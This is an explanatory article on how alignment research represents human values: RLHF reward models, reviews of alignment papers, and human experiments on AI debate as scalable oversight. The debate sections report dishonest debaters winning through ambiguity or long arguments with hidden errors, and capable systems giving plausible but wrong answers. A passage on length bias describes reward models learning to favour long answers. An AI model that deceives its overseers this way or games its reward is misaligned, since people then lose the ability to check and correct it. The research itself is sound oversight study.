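# Social Science in AI Alignment, and Whether Language Data Can Represent a Society's Values

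## What are values, norms and preferences, and how does a language model represent them?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers, its users or society intend. These groups can want different things, so calling a system aligned means little without naming the group it is aligned with. Most current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of it describes its aim as agreement with "human values".

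Psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists studied values long before computer scientists did, and some researchers think alignment would go better if developers borrowed their theories and methods. A related critique is that the usual tools of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, capture a society's values only superficially. These tools include scores for preferred replies and questionnaires put to a model. Both claims depend on terms, such as "values", that people use loosely in everyday speech.

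### Four concepts and one case

Suppose a hospital pharmacist notices that a colleague has prepared a prescription at ten times the intended dose. A nurse catches the error before the patient takes anything, and the pharmacist has to decide whether to report it.

A value is a broad, lasting priority, such as security or equality, that guides a person's judgement across many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs, bound up with feeling, about goals that people find desirable. His theory arranges ten basic values in a circle according to which motives are compatible and which conflict. Schwartz argues that people rank their values, and that because nearly any act serves some values at the expense of others, what people do depends on how they trade them off. He adds that people are seldom aware of their values until those values conflict, as the pharmacist's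 now do. She cares about the safety of patients and about the people she works with, and on an ordinary day she doesn't have to say which matters more. If safety ranks higher for her, the ranking should also show when she buys a car or votes. In Schwartz's account, values differ from norms because they apply across situations in this way.

A norm is an expectation about proper conduct in a particular role or setting, which people maintain through approval and sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think they ought to (a normative expectation). The pharmacist's own opinion about reporting is separate from both expectations, and experiments suggest that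 often only beliefs about what others expect affect behaviour. People can also be wrong about what others think. In a 1972 study, all the landlords interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, the hospital's pharmacists could each favour reporting errors but be sure that the others would resent it, in which case adding up their private opinions would give the wrong answer about the norm.

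Moral judgements concern right and wrong and carry a stronger sense of obligation than most everyday norms. Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, sorts them into four kinds, and the pharmacist can make all four about the same afternoon. "A tenfold dose is bad" is an evaluation. "Staff must report errors" is a norm judgement, which usually comes before an action and guides it. Wrongness judgements apply to intentional violations. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large corpus of American English, Malle found only one that arguably referred to something unintentional. The term therefore fits hiding the dosing error much better than making it by accident. Blame judgements concern how much blame someone deserves, and the pharmacist may blame her colleague less if she knows the colleague was at the end of a double shift.

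A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that someone holds it and it compares one thing with another. If the pharmacist prefers a private word with her colleague to a formal report, her reason could equally be loyalty, fear of the manager or a belief that nobody reads the reports. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture, and the choice alone does not reveal which.

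In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) relate the four concepts in a way that is consistent with most of the social science they review. Values orient preferences, norms specify the proper means in a given setting, and moral judgements mark some of those expectations as right or wrong. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the social science literature blurs moral, social and legal norms together because it focuses mainly on when people obey them. Still, the distinctions are clear enough to show that a fact about one of the four does not by itself establish a fact about another.

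### From text to a score

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. At this stage, the model has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a large model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might.

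Further training turns this into an assistant. Developers first show the model examples of instructions with good responses. Then they ask people to compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Current systems are also trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Some developers train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and some have another language model do the comparing, but both methods still rely on choices between replies.

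The usual reward model rests on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If reply A has reward rA and reply B has reward rB, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Suppose a user asks a chatbot the pharmacist's question. Reply A advises her to talk to the colleague first, and reply B advises her to file a report today. Let A have reward 2 and B reward 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability that A is preferred to B is 7.39 / 10.11, or roughly 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because, as Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters. Both replies could therefore be terrible even though A has a reward of 2.

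Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the raters' choices. For each comparison, the developers compute a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picks A and about 1.31 if she picks B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger correction to the scores. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns to predict what raters choose.

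This calculation leaves out the raters' reasons. One rater may pick A out of concern for the colleague, another because hospitals where she has worked punish people who file reports, and a third because A is better written, but all three choices are recorded as "A over B". The figure of 0.73 could also describe either a group in which everyone leans mildly towards A and would choose it about three times in four, or one in which 73 per cent would always choose A and 27 per cent would always choose B, as a matter of principle. An institution setting a policy on reporting errors would want to know which group it was dealing with.

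A trained reward model can still contain information about reasons. It computes its score from the words of the prompt and the reply, so if raters regularly favour replies that mention the patient's safety, the score can come to depend on such mentions. But the comparisons do not separate the raters' reason from anything else the chosen replies had in common.

### Five forms of representation

Comparing replies is only one way to represent values as data. Here, "NLP-based value representation" means any method that uses data computed from language to represent values. The 281 alignment papers that Dönmez and Falenska reviewed represent values in many ways, including as survey items, profiles inferred from text, plain statements, directions in a model's internal activity and ranked sets of rules. Five forms cover most of this variety.

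| Form | What it stores | In the pharmacist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | A number for each reply, fitted to raters' choices | "Talk to her first" gets 2, "report it today" gets 1 |
| Value label on text | A tag from a fixed list, attached to a sentence or reply | The reply that urges a report carries the tag "security" |
| Value vector | A row of numbers, one for each value in a list, or a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with a value | Security 0.8, benevolence 0.5 |
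| Questionnaire answer | The option a model selects for a survey item, or the probability it gives each option | "Agree" to "Rules matter even when nobody is watching" |
| Written principle | A sentence that developers train or prompt the model to follow | "Put patients' safety before a colleague's reputation" |

Each of these forms leaves out different information. A written principle can state a reason, which a preference score cannot, but someone has to write it and the model has to apply it to cases the writer never considered. A label can show that security is at stake in a reply, but not how much it should count against loyalty. A vector includes those weights but omits the situation that called for them. Only a questionnaire or a written principle has an obvious way to include what the pharmacist thinks her colleagues expect of her, and on Bicchieri's account that belief is half of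 what sustains a norm.

### When a measurement measures something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept that its users say it measures. It differs from reliability, which is the tendency to give the same result under the same conditions. A bathroom scale can show the same figure ten mornings in a row and measure weight well, but it is a poor measure of fitness, because someone who takes up weight training can grow fitter while gaining weight.

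The mismatch is harder to see with moral concepts than with weight and fitness, and even psychologists can miss it for years. Malle lists the questions that published studies have used to measure "moral judgement": how bad the behaviour is, whether it is wrong, whether it is permissible, whether the person should do it, and how much blame the person deserves. These questions are not interchangeable. In a 2012 experiment that Malle describes, the researcher asked people about a theft of clothes worth $1,000, committed by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Ratings of how bad the theft was varied with how close the participant was to the thief, but ratings of how morally wrong it was did not. If the study had asked only one of these questions, its conclusion about whether closeness affects "moral judgement" would have depended on which one it asked.

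The experiment shows why alignment researchers should worry about what a dataset of "value" ratings contains, a problem psychologists have had more practice at spotting than computer scientists. It also shows that researchers who borrow instruments from psychology need to check that they are valid for language models, because an item that works on people may mean something else when a model answers it.

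### The critique, taken apart

The complaint that NLP methods treat values superficially combines four claims: that researchers measure the wrong concept, that the measurement is unstable, that text omits what matters, and that the model learns surface signs. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. For example, a questionnaire could give stable results about the wrong concept, and a model could learn the right concept from data that leave out half the population.

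The criticism that researchers measure the wrong concept is mainly about preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers and finds that most use preferences as a stand-in for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and argues that it loses the "thick" content of values, roughly the context and purpose that a word like "loyal" carries. It also objects that a single utility scale ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. A rater who must pick one of two replies produces a ranking even when she has no ranking in mind.

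It is reasonable to treat preferences as evidence about values. If values orient preferences, then enough preferences, gathered across enough situations, should reveal something about values, even if no single preference takes everything into account. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has a stricter definition, in which a preference in economics is a total evaluation, a judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes that economists need any such definition. A rater's click would already reflect her values if it were a total evaluation, but it seems doubtful that people who compare chatbot replies for pay weigh everything that matters to them. Preferences are weakest as evidence about values where the comparisons come from a narrow set of situations or where different values lead to the same choice.

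Instability is easier to test. If a model's apparent values change when a researcher rewords the question, reorders the options or switches language, they are hard to read as lasting priorities. People's answers also depend on wording. Malle notes that survey respondents do not treat "permissible" and "not forbidden" as equivalent, although the two are equivalent in formal logic. A critic therefore has to show that a model's answers change more than people's do, or enough to overturn the conclusion a researcher drew from them.

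Some argue that text omits what matters, because an utterance gets much of its meaning from outside the words. *Socially Aware Language Technologies* (Yang, Hovy and colleagues, 2024) lists some of what language systems tend to miss, including the speaker, the listener, their relationship, the context, the norms that apply and the speaker's goal. A pharmacist who hears "I'd leave it, if I were you" from a colleague would take it as friendly advice, but from the head of the department it would be closer to a threat. Norms pose a special problem because people can avoid the situations where a norm would apply, so that it never shows in their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the anthropologist Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunters who went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. A record of their behaviour would contain very little sharing,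 even though an obligation to share explains why they hunted alone. Written records may similarly omit rules so familiar that nobody writes them down. It is an open question how much is missing and whether a model trained on vast amounts of text can infer it.

The last charge is that the model learns something easier than values, even though the data may contain the right information. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. A model that developers train to be helpful may learn to write long answers, because long answers earn higher scores whether or not they help anyone. Lambert also lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. He describes training on preferences as largely about style, and he regards this as one of its real benefits. Style is a legitimate thing to learn, but it becomes a problem when developers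 present the result as a model that has learned to care about patients. In the pharmacist's case, a researcher could write the advice to report the error in a curt tone and in a warm one, and compare the scores. She could then keep the tone fixed and reverse the advice. If the scores change with the tone but barely change when she reverses the advice, the reward model has learned how good advice tends to sound.

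## What do alignment papers mean by "human values"?

Whether alignment researchers measure the wrong concept depends partly on which concept they intend to measure. Two groups reviewed papers in 2026 to find out. Smart and colleagues examined what theory of values 94 influential papers implied, and Dönmez and Falenska examined what 281 papers from NLP venues used as the target of alignment. Many papers in both samples don't make this clear.

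### Two reviews

Smart and colleagues started from four papers on training models with human preferences or feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations. The four include Christiano and colleagues (2017), on learning from people's comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022), on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Smart and colleagues then searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, and found 576. They sorted the results by number of citations, dropped papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94, partly because their time was limited.

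Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. They could answer "not applicable" where the paper was ambiguous or gave too little information. The first draft of the form did not ask whether a paper defined values, because the team assumed that papers on value alignment would define them. They added the question after a first reading.

| Question | Result | Agreement between annotators | Cohen's kappa |
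|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Are values preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Are values measurable? | 90% treat them so | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Does the method maximise utility? | 87% yes | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Does the paper say whose values it means? | 91% name no group | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Is the account of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 52.8% | 0.24 |
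| Are values static or dynamic? | 53% static | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Many of the papers use "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. One paper's list of preferences to optimise for includes "helpful" and "formal" but also "sycophantic", which few people would call a value.

Dönmez and Falenska searched by keyword instead of following citations. They took 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP research, and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two terms from a list that included "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". They used software to sort these by topic and removed unrelated topics such as medical text, which left 790. Three annotators read all 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment, and that 281 of those dealt with text and had a social focus.

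The annotators also labelled what each paper was trying to align. The most common label was "underspecified", used when the abstract was unclear. A separate sorting by vocabulary put 75 of the 281 papers under preference optimisation, 45 under bias and 32 under safety. Values, morality and culture together account for 66, less than a quarter. Dönmez and Falenska read all 66 closely and found that some take their definition of values from a named theory and use an instrument that matches it. Others use the word for whatever their method detects or optimises. In the safety papers, the standard of good behaviour often comes from an existing dataset, and the researchers do not systematically check whether criteria written for one population suit another.

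### How far to trust the figures

Smart and colleagues report about 85 per cent overall agreement between their annotators, but the 15 figures in their table average about 70 per cent, and only three are above 85. The higher number may describe agreement after the annotators had talked through some of their differences.

Raw agreement also looks better than it should when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each answer "no definition" for 79 per cent of papers, chosen at random. They will both say no for about 62 per cent of papers and both say yes for about 4 per cent, so they will agree on roughly 67 per cent without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

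kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Observed agreement of 75.1 per cent and chance agreement of 67 per cent give a kappa of about 0.25, close to the average of 0.22 that Smart and colleagues report over pairs of annotators. The 79 per cent figure is therefore less reliable than it looks. Annotators may have disagreed partly because deciding whether a paper "describes" values takes judgement. For example, a paper about training a model to be helpful and harmless arguably describes two values.

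The annotators agreed less often on whether an account was thin or thick, giving the same answer for barely half the papers. But if only 3 per cent of their answers were "thick", most of the disagreement must have been over whether a paper was thin or impossible to classify. It seems safe to conclude that thick accounts were rare, but not to rely on the 66 per cent figure.

The figures on raters have a different problem, because two of them appear to conflict. Smart and colleagues write that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated replies, and that 77 per cent of papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the other 23 per cent, about 126 papers would have had human raters, but the review covered only 94. The review's charts pool all annotators' answers, so some percentages may count answers instead of papers.

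The sampling matters more than any of this. A paper that cites Christiano or Ouyang is quite likely to train a model on preferences, so the selection method partly explains the 82 and 87 per cent. Smart and colleagues say the 87 per cent is unsurprising, because training a model against a reward model already means maximising a utility. They also argue that using such a method commits people to seeing values as individual, static and reducible to one scale, but that doesn't follow, since a teacher who marks essays out of 100 need not believe that good writing is a single quantity. The sample also ends in 2024, and sorting by citations favours older papers, so it is weak evidence about recent work on serving people whose values differ.

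Dönmez and Falenska's sample does not depend on four seed papers and runs into 2025, but it also has gaps. It covers one research community, in English, and the labels come from titles and abstracts, so a paper labeled "underspecified" may still define its terms in the body. They also left "norm" out of the search terms because it returned too many irrelevant papers, so work on social norms may be missing. Still, two quite different samples indicate that alignment researchers commonly write about values without saying what they mean by the word or whose values they have in mind, although the exact share is uncertain.

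### The argument against preferences

A missing definition would matter less if preferences were a good substitute for values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they are not. They break the preference-based approach into four theses:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should be designed to do the same.
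3. An AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. An AI system aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

In machine learning, the thesis about how people act usually takes the form

P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

where P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, and β is how reliably she picks what is best for her. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. It treats mistakes as random noise, whereas psychologists have found that people err in systematic ways, for instance by weighing losses more heavily than gains. Choices alone also cannot separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes. If a researcher reverses the sign of both β and the utilities, every probability stays the same. A pharmacist who reliably picks what she wants and one who reliably picks what she wants least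 would leave identical data. Nobody takes the second possibility seriously, but it is the researcher's assumptions that exclude it.

A utility function also ranks every pair of options, including those that someone may be unable to rank, such as the loss of the pyramids and the loss of the panda. If the person thought the two losses were equally bad, sparing one small pyramid would make losing the rest the better option, but they may well still be unable to choose. Some experimental evidence supports this. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, cites a study by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

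The thesis about rationality matters because many alignment researchers have expected advanced AI systems to maximise utility whatever their designers intend. In that case, people's values would have to fit into a utility function, even if they fit badly. The usual defence of the thesis is that anyone who violates the theory can be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each trade and end up with what she started with, minus the money. Similar arguments are meant to show that a rational agent must be able to rank all its options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, reply that an agent that cannot rank some options can avoid exploitation by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

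They add that the theory gives no guidance on which preferences are worth having. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. On that view, a perfect record of what people prefer would still be the wrong target. This is much more radical than the complaint that preferences are a poor measure of values, and it requires someone to decide which aspirations count.

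Even one person's preferences are a difficult target, because they change as the person learns, takes up new ways of life and adapts to what is available. A pharmacist who spends ten years in a hospital that punishes people for reporting errors may come to prefer not to report them, and it is not obvious that an assistant should help her act on that preference. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly form their preferences through interaction with a system, so a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. A developer who measures success by satisfied preferences also cannot tell whether a system has respected what its users wanted or changed it. This objection is serious for a long-term personal assistant but hardly matters for a program that helps with a single tax return.

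The theoretical case for combining many people's preferences comes from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's preferences fit a utility function, that the AI system also maximises expected utility, and that it prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Provided that people also share the same beliefs, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

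U(x) = w1U1(x) + w2U2(x) + … + wnUn(x)

The theorem does not specify the weights, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. It also does not apply if people's preferences leave some options unranked.

RLHF combines preferences in a different way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 result that pooling comparisons from many raters is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose 60 raters rank three replies to the pharmacist in the order "report it today", "talk to her first", "say nothing", and another 40 rank them "talk to her first", "say nothing", "report it today". With two points for first place and one for second, reporting gets 120 points, talking gets 140 and silence gets 40. Talking wins, although a majority put reporting first. Without the option of saying nothing, reporting would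 have won by 60 to 40, so including that option changed the result even though no rater ranked it first and nobody chose for it to have that effect.

Pooling can also mix up answers to different questions. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that produces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers is a fair way to find out how much enjoyment the chatbot would bring, but a poor way to find out whether it should produce the stories. Li makes a related point about hospitals, where nurses may learn to put patient advocacy first and physicians to concentrate on accurate diagnosis. A dataset that combines the two groups could hide this difference.

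Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their arguments brief and do not intend any of them to be decisive. The objections about change and pooling seem the most damaging in practice, because developers train general assistants on the combined choices of many raters. The argument about rational agents matters less to whether today's preference data capture anyone's values.

### Preferences as a working proxy

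Developers can reply that they never claimed to capture human values. Ouyang and colleagues, quoted by Smart and colleagues, wrote that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". OpenAI's post about the model lists further influences, including its customers and its API policies. It also says that OpenAI chose labellers who did well on a screening test about sensitive prompts, and that none of this guarantees alignment with the preferences of any broader group. OpenAI tested the model with labellers who had produced none of the training data. A good result would show that the preferences carry over to other labellers, but it would not show that the public shares them.

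Other papers leave values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and colleagues (2023), who assume that a superhuman research model can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about values. That assumption may or may not be right, but they state it explicitly. A count of missing definitions can't distinguish a deliberate omission like this from an oversight.

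Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They think that learned rewards suit narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another. They also concede that preferences can serve as proxies for values, though not as the target of alignment. They point out that developers usually ask RLHF raters how well a reply follows an instruction, or whether it is harmful, rather than what they personally want, so the raters' choices are evidence about a standard for assistants. If so, part of the problem with RLHF is how it is described, and a developer could correct the description without changing the training.

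The proxy defence works only for developers who say what the proxy stands for and who supplied it, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Many of the papers in Smart and colleagues' sample name no group and give no number of raters, so readers cannot judge where the proxy might fail. The defence is also harder to make when another language model does the rating, as in a growing number of these papers, because there may be no group of labellers whose preferences the result reflects. It also does not cover bolder claims. Leike and colleagues (2018), whom Smart and colleagues also quote, described their approach as neutral between ethical paradigms provided that people supply enough feedback, but if some values have no common measure, more feedback will not produce one.

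Careful wording in a paper may also have little effect on how people understand the product. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose models from the AI company Anthropic for access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method aligns them with values. They report that no independent body had evaluated this claim. Researchers who define their target only by general preferences could easily follow Dönmez and Falenska's recommendation to avoid the term "human values" unless they can justify the step from preferences to values.

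### Which social science?

One remedy is to borrow better concepts from the social sciences, but developers may borrow only the parts that already resemble their own methods. Sloane and Moss (2019) warned of this before chatbots were widespread, in *AI's social sciences deficit*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They observed that technologists were turning to social scientists for help with harmful or biased AI and with aligning AI to human values. They argued that technologists "would do better by making full use of the social sciences", including qualitative methods, instead of adopting only the quantitative ones.

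Their comment is an argument, not a survey of the field, but the later reviews are fairly consistent with it. Dönmez and Falenska found that researchers who grounded values in an established theory had mostly adapted surveys, inventories and tests. Smart and colleagues say that anthropology has perhaps the most theory and data on human values of any field, but that alignment researchers have so far ignored it. One exception is a 2024 study, described by Li, in which Bergman and colleagues gathered norms for AI from historically disadvantaged communities in the United States and found that these norms differed from developers' rules. A developer who only asked the same people to pick between two replies might have missed the difference, since they could choose only between the replies shown.

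The preference for numbers is partly practical. Reward models learn from large numbers of comparable judgements, and a researcher's account of how nurses on one ward talk about mistakes does not come in that form. Smart and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to score papers for thick and thin accounts of values. They admit that their questions were hard to reduce to two or three answers and that their annotators were not interchangeable. That fits NYU's 2019 summary of Sloane and Moss's argument, in which a qualitative approach acknowledges that researchers bring their own biases to the work. A standard reward model, by contrast, treats raters as interchangeable. Developers who took the qualitative tradition seriously would have to record who made each judgement and in what circumstances.

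## Can experiments on human judgement make human feedback more reliable?

Developers can also keep asking people to compare replies, and draw on psychology to study how they make those comparisons. Irving and Askell, then both at OpenAI, proposed this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that developers should test a method of questioning on people before using it to train machines, and that most AI safety researchers lacked the background to run such tests.

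### Why more answers are not enough

Irving and Askell assume that human values are too complicated to write down as simple rules, so a model has to learn them from people's judgements, as in RLHF. If people answered reliably, only the machine learning could go wrong. But people have biases, such as favouring their own group, and they often lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, can take expertise in both medicine and law. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thought than a rater can give them. *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's short summary of the paper, adds that judgements of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally".

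Collecting more answers averages out random mistakes but leaves shared ones in place. If most raters believe that a tenfold dose of some drug is harmless, a million of their answers will only reinforce the error in the model. Irving and Askell expect this problem to grow as systems become more capable, because a capable system can give answers that sound right but contain errors raters don't notice.

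They would like to train on the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. They call this "reflective equilibrium", a term from philosophy, and admit that it may not be well defined for real people. Still, asking someone whether she prefers A to B in light of a particular argument may bring her closer to it than asking only which she prefers. An experiment with people can help to show whether it does.

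### How debate works

The method they examine in most detail is debate, which Irving and two colleagues had proposed in 2018. It has four steps:

1. Someone asks a question, and two AI systems propose different answers.
2. The systems take turns to defend their own answer and attack the other.
3. A human judge, who knows less than either system, reads the transcript and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
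4. Developers use the verdict as the training signal, so that one system's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose a traveller asks where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska while another recommends Bali. The Alaska system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the Alaska system has no answer. The traveller may never have thought about passports, but she can follow the exchange and choose Bali. She has seen only one of many possible arguments, but if the Alaska system is good at predicting which arguments win, its choice of the passport argument suggests that its other arguments were no better.

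Debate depends on the hypothesis that telling the truth is the best way to win. Irving and Askell think that debate amplifies a judge's good and bad tendencies. A judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out could reach better verdicts than she would alone, but one who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed would reward systems for confirming them. Debate may help when judges are above some threshold of ability and do harm when they are below it, although Irving and Askell call this idea only an intuition. A later post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, still treats systematic human error as a weakness of debate.

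In 2019, no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell wanted to study the judge, so they suggested that people play the debaters. They built a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One player tells the truth and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles on the image to support their claims, and each reveals a single pixel at the end. In informal play, the honest player usually won, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could also expose the liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people are slow to invent details. This might not work on an AI system, which might invent them quickly.

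A trial with specialists in theoretical computer science went worse. The lay judge picked the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. OpenAI's human experiments in 2020 found a more worrying flaw. Dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose errors were hard to find, according to *Cognitive Science*, a UK AISI research agenda that builds on Irving and Askell's paper. OpenAI's researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity.

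These results support the approach, since a few people found problems that would have been expensive to discover after training a model. Failures in these experiments are also more likely to carry over to AI systems than successes are. If a human liar can beat the rules, a more capable AI system probably can too, but rules that stop human liars may still fail against a system that finds tricks no human liar thought of.

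### What happened when people judged

A test of debate needs questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard reading-comprehension questions. The debaters were people who could read the passage, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations the debaters revealed. Other judges instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for one answer and was right half the time. Judges chose the correct answer more often with debate. Michael and colleagues also compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones, and found evidence that greater skill made debate work better and the single adviser work worse. In 52 per cent of judges' errors with a human adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

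Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then had language models debate, again using a text the judges couldn't see. Human judges made fewer errors with debate than with a single adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In both experiments, though, the debaters had an unusual advantage because they could quote from a document that contained the answer. It was less clear whether debate would help people who already had beliefs about the subject.

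Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, once before and once after talking with either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. They could question the AIs, which had reference sources to cite.

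*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with 507 people across five conditions. The questions covered topics in science and technology that few laypeople know about, and around half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed might have to judge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Each judge read one debate, in which two copies of the same model had three turns of up to 100 words each.

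| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

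Debate raised accuracy in both experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, both groups improved by about seven points, which is encouraging evidence that judges can change their minds for good reasons. The gain in the 2026 experiment is larger but harder to interpret, because judges in the debate condition started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished not far above it. Judges who had an adviser started ten points higher and the two groups finished about nine points apart, so the difference in gains exaggerates the difference between the methods.

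The single adviser is also a weak baseline. It argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always follows its advice will score 50 per cent. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, only 49.3 per cent of judges who started with the right answer ended with it after the adviser argued against it. Developers checking a real system usually face a different problem, because the system is right most of the time and they know it.

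Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested that situation with 192 people. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person received four questions, and the model's answers to exactly three of them were right. After talking to the model, people answered 71 per cent correctly, less than the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting all its answers.

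Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which is roughly a debate with one turn each. This did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it made people less likely to defer to the model. Talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave its answer by about five on average without the arguments, and by about three with them. Someone who began at even odds would move to 83 per cent without the arguments and 74 per cent with them. This scepticism helps when the model is wrong, and an exploratory analysis did find higher accuracy on those questions. But it hurts accuracy when the model is right, so the benefit depends on how often the model errs. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

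Debate seems to protect people from a misleading adviser. There is less reason to think it helps them improve on a system that is usually right, which developers will need people to do if they want human feedback to correct the system.

### Several judges, or none

Irving and Askell also asked whether groups might judge better than individuals. A result known as Condorcet's jury theorem gives some reason for hope. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

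P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, so the vote is less accurate than a single judge.

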